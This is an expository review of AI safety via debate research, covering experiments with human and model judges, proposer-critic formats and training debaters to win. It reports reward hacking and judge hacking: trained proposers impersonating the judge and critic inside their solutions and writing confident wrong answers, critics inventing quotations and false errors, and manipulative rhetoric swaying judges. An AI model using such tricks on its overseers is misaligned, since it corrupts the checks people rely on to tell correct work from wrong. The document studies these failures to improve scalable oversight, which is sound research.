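Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three rounds of at most 100 words each. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people each chose a statement, read one debate and then chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

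The table shows how accurate people and several model judges were before and after a debate. These model judges had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
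| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People improved by 16 points (p = 0.028), but stayed about the same with a consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma 3 4B got much worse. The other changes could be due to chance, although the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was close to significant.

The evidence that people improved is stronger than the evidence for a truth advantage. Before the debate they did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards they chose the correct side 57.6% of the time, only 15 points more often than the incorrect side. The percentages correspond to 92 people, so the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the correct side's true win rate could still be 50%. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the more confident ones, gave a better result, which rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after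 it.

Most of the models had far less room to improve, since they probably knew many of the facts from their training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief the judge already holds. This fits the earlier contrast between hidden texts and visible problems. If they are right, the result for people does not apply directly to mathematics, where a weak judge usually has all the information but lacks the skill to use it.

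In another version, the researchers instructed model judges to start from a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The correct debater failed to persuade either model in most cases, though a judge that kept the false belief may just have been following its instructions.

The same caveat applies to the juries of identical models, in which judges in a correct minority yielded to the majority more often than judges in a wrong one. This happened in panels of three and panels of seven (16.5% against 8.6% in the latter). In the three-judge panels, the correct minority had reported more confidence, but after controlling for confidence, the difference in how often judges yielded could have been due to chance (p = 0.22).

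### Rhetoric that works for either side

A weak false argument may be enough to persuade a judge if the persuader can make it sound better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit, and another accused an innocent suspect whom readers had often thought guilty. The judges had not read the story. The debaters were told to stick to its facts but could interpret them freely.

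The researchers produced one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones for each story, making 68 debates across all the stories. In each manipulated debate, one debater used one of four techniques: repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge's thinking, using common fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or arguing at greater length. This debater accused the real culprit in half of the manipulated debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. The researchers kept the other side's arguments the same so they could separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

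Each of 369 people judged one debate. Manipulation moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002) towards the side that used it. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study cannot show which of them work.

The effect looks large compared with the advantage of being right. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. If the two groups were about equal in size, the correct side won roughly 52% of the debates, about 4 points more than the wrong side. A shift of 8.6 points towards the wrong side would put the correct side behind. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always went first in two of the stories and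 always second in the other two, so differences between the stories could also explain it.

The 8.6 points may overstate the usual effect of such techniques. The researchers first tried every manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. But a persuader trained to win would select its arguments in much the same way, so the figure may be a fair guide to the effect that training could produce. The study did not test debates in which both sides use the techniques, where much of the effect might cancel out.

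Only 30% of the judges could tell which side had used a manipulative style. Of those, 48% voted for that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other considerations, such as motive. These judges chose what to focus on, so directing other judges to the physical evidence might not help them as much. The closest equivalent to physical evidence in mathematics would be a calculation that the judge can redo.

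## Does an independent critic help a judge reject wrong solutions?

When an experimenter assigns one debater the wrong answer, the result depends on both how well that debater lies and how well the other refutes. Elasky and colleagues let the models choose their own positions instead. In their format, proposer-critic debate, one copy of a model (the proposer) writes a solution to a problem. Another copy (the critic) reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

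In this format, no model has to defend an answer it believes is false. A wrong solution is normally an honest mistake, and a critic that thinks a solution is right can say so. It also had a reason to, because under its instructions it would lose if it disagreed with a solution that the judge accepted. The format therefore tests how well a critic can refute a wrong solution, but shows little about how hard a deliberate lie would be to refute. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' post on these experiments, objected that the format was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they also wanted to test a zero-sum version.

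The comparison with consultancy is also fairer than in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, which assigned consultants an answer at random. Here the consultant defends the solution it wrote, so consultancy differs from debate only in having no critic.

### Fewer wrong solutions accepted

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests to check the programs, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The debater was better than the judge at the task in all five pairs. The difference was largest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%.

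Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have looked fairly accurate. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is 2h / (2h + e), where h is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict and e is its total number of errors. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that approved every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, because its F1 for "incorrect" would be zero.

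The table compares consultancy with debate, and its arrows point from consultancy to debate. The last two columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
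| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs. For the other two, the changes could be due to chance, although the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

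Among the three pairs that improved, wrongly accepted solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts. Since most solutions were correct, this drop cut the number of wrong solutions accepted by between a third and just over half. The puzzle results come from few cases. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 22 of 45 wrong solutions in consultancy and 10 in debate.

This pattern is expected if exposing a real flaw is easier than making a correct solution look flawed. The critic can name an input on which a wrong program fails, and no such input exists for a correct program. If the critic had only made the judge more suspicious, the judge would have rejected more correct solutions too.

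The pattern is less clear when the baseline is a judge that sees only the solution, with no defense of it. Adding the critic's opening statement lowered Qwen3.5-35B's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 35.0 points and raised its rate for correct ones by 1.8 points, as the asymmetry predicts. But it raised Opus 4.5's acceptance rate for both, by 33.3 points for correct solutions and 8.5 points for wrong ones. Opus 4.5 had rejected about a third of the correct solutions on its own, and the critic's agreement with them seems to have led it to accept more of them. For this pair, the critic helped mainly by endorsing correct solutions, not by refuting wrong ones.

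The gain also depends on the judge's instructions, which originally urged it to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. With simpler instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Extra computing power does not seem to explain the gain. When the same judge had two independent consultants instead of one, its macro-F1 rose by only 2.1 points, which could be chance.

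### The critic's margin over the judge

The fact that checking a solution is easier than writing one cannot explain why a critic helped some pairs but not others. All five debaters were better at checking, with 76–91% accuracy compared with solve rates of 60–74%, and this was also true of the two pairs that did not improve.

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that do match the results. The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of repeating it. The next table shows the critic's margin over the judge in macro-F1 and how often the judge did its own checking. The margins for the first three pairs are calculated from the published error rates.

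| Debater and judge | Critic's margin | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | about 19 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | about 18 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | about 12 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | slightly below zero | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.7 points | 67% | 53% |

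The checking rates come from transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. Claude Opus read them and noted whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the code or working out the puzzle's rule. No person reviewed these labels, so the drop from 82% to 31% is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

One programming problem was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program rejected s only when it was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the solution, it retraced the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge rederived it and tried n = 3 and s = 3, an input neither debater had tried. With three nodes the sum is at least 5, so the program should have rejected that input, but it accepted it.

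The gpt-oss judge ignored an equally useful objection. When the input was 0, the program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named this input but got the program's output wrong. The judge then wrongly wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for 0, and approved the program with 99% confidence. As in the deduction problems that Kenton's team examined, the critic found the flaw but the judge did not act on it.

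Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the data cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so some other effect of capability could explain the difference in results.

Another experiment also suggests that the margin matters. The researchers kept the Qwen3.5-122B debates but replaced the 35B judge with another copy of the 122B model. The judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.83 in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. This is expected if a critic helps less when the judge is nearly as good at spotting errors.

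### Does the judge follow the argument or the critic?

In the successful pairs, judges that saw the critic's opinion scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. They may have checked each objection or just copied the critic's verdict. Copying would still improve the judge's accuracy when the critic is honest and more capable, but it would not protect against a deceptive critic.

The later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict much of the time, even though they were instructed to check for themselves. Recall is the share of solutions of a given kind that a judge labels correctly. For Qwen3.5-35B, it was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The two judges that gained nothing on programming showed similar drops.

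This is hard to reconcile with Qwen3.5-35B's checking rate of 98%. It may be partly because critics tend to be wrong about the hardest problems, which the judge would also struggle with unaided. The critic and the judge also came from the same model family and may have tended to miss the same errors. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts. Comparing a full objection with a bare "I disagree" would show how much the argument contributes.

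The critics usually erred by approving wrong solutions. They objected to a correct solution in 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle debates and 3.0–10.7% of the programming debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that false objections are easier to make plausible in programming, because a critic can describe a run of the program that would never happen. In one case, the critic's description left out a line that updated a counter, and the critic concluded that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated the same run.

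### Do rebuttals help?

The critic's opening statement provided all the measurable benefit. Removing the two later rounds made no significant difference to macro-F1 in the successful pairs, and the judge gave the same verdict with or without them 94–99% of the time. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the later rounds turned 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the error rate hardly changed.

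The halving argument from complexity theory therefore cannot explain these gains, because it needs several rounds to narrow the dispute. The format also gave the models little chance to narrow it, since both sides wrote at the same time and neither could answer the other's latest point until the next round. The test did not cover training, where critics rewarded for winning might learn to use the later rounds better.

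In an earlier experiment, arguments had made judging less accurate. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. They used weaker models, such as GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Showing the judge only the proposed solutions usually worked as well as debate or better. In one programming format with two proposers, the judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy when both proposers were wrong. Elasky and Nakasako suspected that the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and assumed that one had to be right.

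Elasky and colleagues later blamed faulty programming tests for much of this. Their review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 original tasks, including tests that rejected programs that met the specification, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts. But faulty programming tests do not explain why debate also trailed consultancy on ARC-AGI puzzles, by 72.6% to 78.0% with GPT-5-mini and a single proposer. When the debaters could choose the best of four drafts for each speech, debate led by 80.1% to 75.0%, so weak arguments may partly explain why it had trailed.

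### The results on mathematics

Elasky and colleagues at first left out mathematics because solutions often reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that this happened even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. In one pilot debate, the proposer found the right answer but never proved the step that the rest of the solution relied on, and the critic accepted that step without checking it. In another, about sharing candy among 25 students, the critic confirmed the arithmetic behind a wrong answer of 300 but did not question the proposer's reading of the problem.

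The later version of the post adds results on more than 700 olympiad-level problems for each of three pairs, still scored by the final answer. The table shows the judge's macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
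| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat consultancy for the first two pairs, but the improvement for the weakest pair could be due to chance. Plain accuracy rose less, by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 points for gpt-oss.

The results are less favourable when compared with those of a judge that saw only the solution. Consultancy made all three judges worse, because a one-sided defence persuaded them to accept more wrong answers. On mathematics, there is good evidence that a critic can counteract a misleading defence, but only the larger Qwen pair did better with a critic than with the solution alone. For gpt-oss, the debate did little more than undo the harm done by the proposer's defence.

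Final-answer scoring cannot show whether a critic helps with full proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI agent for open mathematical problems, gives a few examples. On one problem, a critic that had seen earlier attempts accepted unfinished versions of a proof seven times. A critic without that history rejected all seven, and human referees also found the submitted proof incomplete. On another problem, a critic approved a proof that relied on a claim its references did not establish. On a third, the critic rejected a proof at every stage, although the referees considered it correct apart from minor revisions. A critic's independence may therefore matter, but it does not prevent the critic from accepting flawed proofs or rejecting sound ones.

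### Choosing solutions that survive criticism

A critic could be useful even if the judge's individual verdicts are unreliable, as long as correct solutions tend to score higher than wrong ones after criticism. Arcadia Alignment tested this by simulating training without changing any model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored solutions by estimating the probability that they were correct. The experimenters then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and submitted the one with the highest score.

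If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, the one in position r is chosen with probability (r/50)^n − ((r−1)/50)^n. The top solution is chosen 2% of the time when n is 1 and 33% of the time when n is 20. Raising n therefore favours the solutions the judge scores highest, much as training would.

On ten programming problems that Sonnet 4.6 usually failed, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone led to judge hacking: the proposer won more often but gave fewer correct solutions. When the score also took a critique into account, the proposer won less often and its accuracy no longer fell.

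Unlike the critic in Elasky's format, which could agree, the critic in this experiment had to attack every solution, so all of its critiques of correct solutions were fabricated. Selection still favoured correct solutions, so the real objections must on the whole have counted more against wrong solutions than the fabricated ones did against correct solutions. This supports the asymmetry for both kinds of dishonesty, but only in relative terms, because the judge could have rejected many correct solutions and still ranked them above the wrong ones.

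The most effective critiques gave a numerical counterexample. In one problem, a walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms of length M and moves at random, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. The proposer guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which fitted the sample in the problem statement. One critic tried several small cases but found no mismatch, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic tried two arms of length 1, calculated an answer of 4 and pointed out that the formula gives 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, so the judge was right to reject the formula but missed the error in the critic's calculation.

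Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one did not clearly make the selected solutions more accurate. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one. Adding a round for the proposer to reply raised accuracy on the programming problems and on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, unlike in Elasky's experiments. Replies may matter more when the critic has to object to everything, because the proposer can then answer the invented objections. On Lean proofs, however, the reply lowered accuracy, and giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

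The main results cover only 28 problems. The experimenters also switched off the debaters' reasoning to save money, so the critics often claimed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the critics had given the judge reason to distrust them.

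## What do debaters learn when they are trained to win mathematics debates?

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments had not been trained to win debates, and they usually made an honest attempt to check the solution. But the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about debaters that have searched for whatever arguments win. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and gradually shifts towards what scored well. If some kind of lie reliably fools the judge, the model will probably learn to use it regularly.

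Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting the best of many samples. This takes less compute but cannot optimise as far, because it selects only among responses the model already writes, and does so separately for each question. Arcadia's researchers warned that real training might favour universal tricks, which fool the judge whatever the question.

Earlier training experiments used stories that only the debaters could read, whereas the judge in the 2026 mathematics experiments could read the whole problem. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), one of the earlier studies, found a small but significant link between how well a model won debates and how well its debates led the judge to the correct answer. Training a model to argue unopposed was less productive, partly because the judge was easier to exploit without an opposing debater.

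### When nobody objects

Zhou shows how training can go wrong without an opponent. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each grade-school problem in a set from GSM8K, then judged its own answers without seeing the correct one. Training made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. A hidden check compared the final answers with the correct ones but played no part in the training. Zhou also restricted the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low.

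After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%. The model's accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The acceptance rate then exceeds the accuracy by (1 − a)f − am, which is at most 1 − a. A model therefore has the most to gain from sounding right when it is working near the limit of its ability. At an accuracy of 21%, the maximum excess is 79 percentage points, and the excess reached 73.5 points with training. When the model could reason freely, its accuracy started at 84%, so the maximum was 16 points, and the excess was only 8.6.

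Judges that had taken no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a larger Gemma model. A panel that accepted an answer only when three different models agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers that were accepted contained arithmetic errors, but they were neatly laid out and shorter than before, without impressive language as padding.

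The model easily learned to write convincing false solutions. It did not intend to deceive anyone; training kept the errors that the judge accepted. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, however, the judge's acceptance rate rose clearly in only three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

When the judge was told to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou cut this to 1.2% by making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it had to judge. But the judge, Qwen3-4B, can solve 93% of these problems when it reasons freely. On harder programming problems, writing its own answer first made the weakest judge slightly easier to fool, because most of its solutions were wrong. Such a judge needs outside help, and Zhou describes debate as a separate mechanism that might provide it.

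### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this in a 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, using problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions as the proposer and objected to them as the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems kept out of training. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

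The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The proposer's reward was the fraction of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remainder, so six votes out of eight gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the debates, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic and a second with rewards for matching the correct answer. The second proposer's results show roughly the best that training could achieve.

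Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising even after its accuracy peaked and began to fall. The proposer learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also learned to impersonate the judge or the absent critic inside its own solutions. It did this in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Over training, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

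In one problem, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in that order over the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, which gives 2^7 = 128 possible piles, and that letter 9 would then arrive and be typed first. It added imaginary comments in which the critic and the judge found no fault, and the real judge accepted 128.

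One sentence would have refuted this lie, but nobody in the training was there to refute it. Letter 9 might arrive and leave the pile before lunch, or arrive when the secretary has already typed some of the afternoon's letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all 128 possible piles gives 704.

To track such failures, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. A judge that is always right scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.69. If tricks lead it to accept 68 correct and 27 wrong solutions, it is still right 71% of the time, but its score falls to 0.15.

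This score fell steadily without a critic. Adding one kept it stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for the proposer trained on correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the peak accuracy that the proposer lost by learning from a fallible judge.

The two-point difference is less certain than it looks. It comes from four runs with a critic and three without, and Kenton and colleagues admit that their statistics overstate the certainty by treating several answers to one problem as independent. The critic's more important benefit is that accuracy stayed high. The researchers could identify the 72.6% peak only because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, nobody would know when to stop training, and it would continue after accuracy began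 to fall.

The ability to fool the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The proposer that learned from correct answers had a much larger gap between its rewards on training problems and on new ones than the proposers that learned from the judge. Kenton and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. This fits Arcadia's warning about universal tricks, since a proposer could learn a habit from a few exploitable problems and then use it on the rest.

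It is unclear whether the critic has to learn too. Arcadia found that selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing to what an ordinary critic achieved. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer trained did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the two must train together. The results may differ because a proposer can learn to get around a fixed critic during long training, which is hardly possible when solutions are only selected from 50 existing ones. Arcadia's researchers suggested that stronger critics might matter only once the proposer starts to exploit the fixed one.

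### How the critic won its debates

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Some critics were told to act as an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and never misleads the judge. Others were told to present the strongest possible evidence against the solution. Both groups ended up behaving the same way because they had the same reward.

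The trained critic relied on two strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer had really skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also complained about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These complaints occasionally won some of the eight votes but seldom a majority.

The valid objections could be sophisticated. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise a quantity that depended on a sum E. It calculated a lower limit for E, about 3.62, and assumed that E could reach it. The critic made the decisive objection that at this value a certain cubic equation had only one real solution, while the problem needed three. The judge, a weaker model, was able to verify this. It found that at the limit three real solutions would have to coincide, which is possible only if E is 3, so it rejected the answer.

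In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of x, 64 and 1/4, for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the proposer had contradicted itself about the case where the first term is zero. The judge checked the algebra, found that the proposer had handled that case properly, and dismissed the objection. With this judge, a proposer with a correct answer could withstand a fabricated critique without replying.

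That result depended on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, which the researchers enforced by deducting from the reward for longer ones. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Kenton and colleagues report in a separate account of the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. One would expect this when nearly every solution loses, because a correct solution then earns hardly more than a wrong one and the proposer has little to learn from.

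Even under the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and announced a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". At 150 words they became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy held. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They also point out that the critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes. It can choose the objection most likely to work, so the proposer has to prepare for every possible one.

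Word limits treat only the symptom and leave the judge's other weaknesses in place. They can also make a critic less useful, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that cannot explain an error helps the judge no more than one that missed it.

The critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly, which suggests that honest persuasion was harder to learn. Unlike the critic in the main experiment, this critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Even a critic that can identify the correct verdict may earn more reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

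### A judge that cannot solve the problems

The standard judge could solve two thirds of the problems alone, so it did not depend entirely on the debaters. To make it more dependent, Kenton and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words. Judge hacking became much worse, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, often in capitals. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes.

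In the sweets problem, this critic might claim that the solution contains the words "half of 48 is 26". Anybody can disprove that by looking at the solution. The invented quotations show that a judge may fail to make even the simplest check, and that a critic in training will take advantage of it. Because they are so easy to disprove, we learn little from them about how hard it is to refute a clever lie.

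The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable when the proposer could rebut the critic, less reliable when the critic had the last word, and least reliable with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy reached under the standard judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had made no difference.

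In one debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem involving the equations y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. The critic urged the judge to look carefully at the calculus but named no error, which resembles the vague allegations that Barnes and Christiano worried about. The proposer answered that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed.

This supported using several rounds of debate, since a reply can expose a bluff that the judge would otherwise have believed. But in its rebuttals the proposer also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic of dishonesty. The verdicts still became less reliable as training went on. They started out less reliable than with the standard judge and no rebuttal, and declined at about the same rate.

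### Proposers told to lie

In a further test, the researchers told the proposer to solve the problem privately, then deceive the judge by planting one subtle mistake that changed the final answer. The proposer's reward was still the share of votes it won.

At first, the proposer followed the instruction to give a wrong answer, but clumsily. In some solutions it jumped to an answer that its working did not support, and in one it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of proposers without the instruction.

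Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was an easier way to win. That is evidence for one version of the claim about lying, that a model that can solve a problem and is free to choose does better with the truth than with a deliberate fallacy. The proposer abandoned the instruction even when it had no critic, so the judge alone was enough to make the clumsy lies a poor strategy. The result is therefore weak evidence that critics can refute lies.

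Kenton and colleagues' experiment also never rewarded the proposer for lying well, and the proposer could avoid the difficulty of lying by telling the truth. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, by contrast, earned a positive reward only for wrong solutions, and it learned to write ones that fooled its verifier. A model with some other incentive to get a false answer accepted would not switch to the truth. Kenton and colleagues describe their instruction as a relatively mild test and leave learned deception for future work.

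The proposer did not stay honest after it abandoned the instruction. Without a critic and with the weakened judge, it learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training, and then learned to hack the judge. It no longer planted known errors, but it still wrote whatever sounded convincing.

The same treatment did not make the critic honest. When the researchers told the critic to get wrong verdicts from the weakened judge, its early critiques were vague and pedantic, and it often missed obvious errors or accepted them. Later in training it claimed to find arithmetic errors that did not exist, and the judge accepted these claims. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did against a critic with the ordinary instruction.

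### Better solutions and worse verdicts

These two outcomes diverged more sharply in a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss. Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model as both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a widely used collection of competition questions, with a weaker Llama model as the judge. The solutions became more accurate during training, and improved more than they did without a critic. But the judge's verdicts became much less accurate because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and denounced it in the second.

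A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, probably because training responds to differences between rewards. Suppose a judge under the critic's influence accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Most solutions lose, but a correct one still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the proposer keeps learning to be correct. This signal disappears only when the critic wins regardless of the solution.

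The two teams emphasise different causes. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic is rewarded for every rejection, has no incentive to be honest and speaks last. Kenton and colleagues point to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and the judge could already assess them well. Kenton's team thinks this led the other team to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models, with no limit on reasoning.

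The evidence on the critic's behaviour fits the first explanation better. Kenton and colleagues' critic also hacked the judge when it had no word limit, even though the problems were hard and nobody had handicapped the model. It bluffed again when the judge was weak, and in that case giving the proposer the last word made the verdicts more reliable. The word limit and the stronger judge therefore seem more likely than the harder problems to explain the better result, but the two experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a reasonable guess. The MATH results also come from a single random starting point for each condition.

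### Training a prover and an estimator

Prover-estimator debate changes the rules in a different way, by having one side give probabilities instead of pointing out flaws. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models of one, three and eight billion parameters to play it, using reading comprehension rather than mathematics.

The prover started from the claim that a certain answer was correct and broke it into smaller claims. A much stronger model checked the last one. Training penalised the estimator by (y − p)², where p is the probability it gave that a claim was true, and y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. An estimator that always answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. Training rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for reaching correct answers.

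Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its penalties fluctuated without clear improvement. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. The larger models did no better. In a sample debate with the middle-sized model, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they should have supported, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

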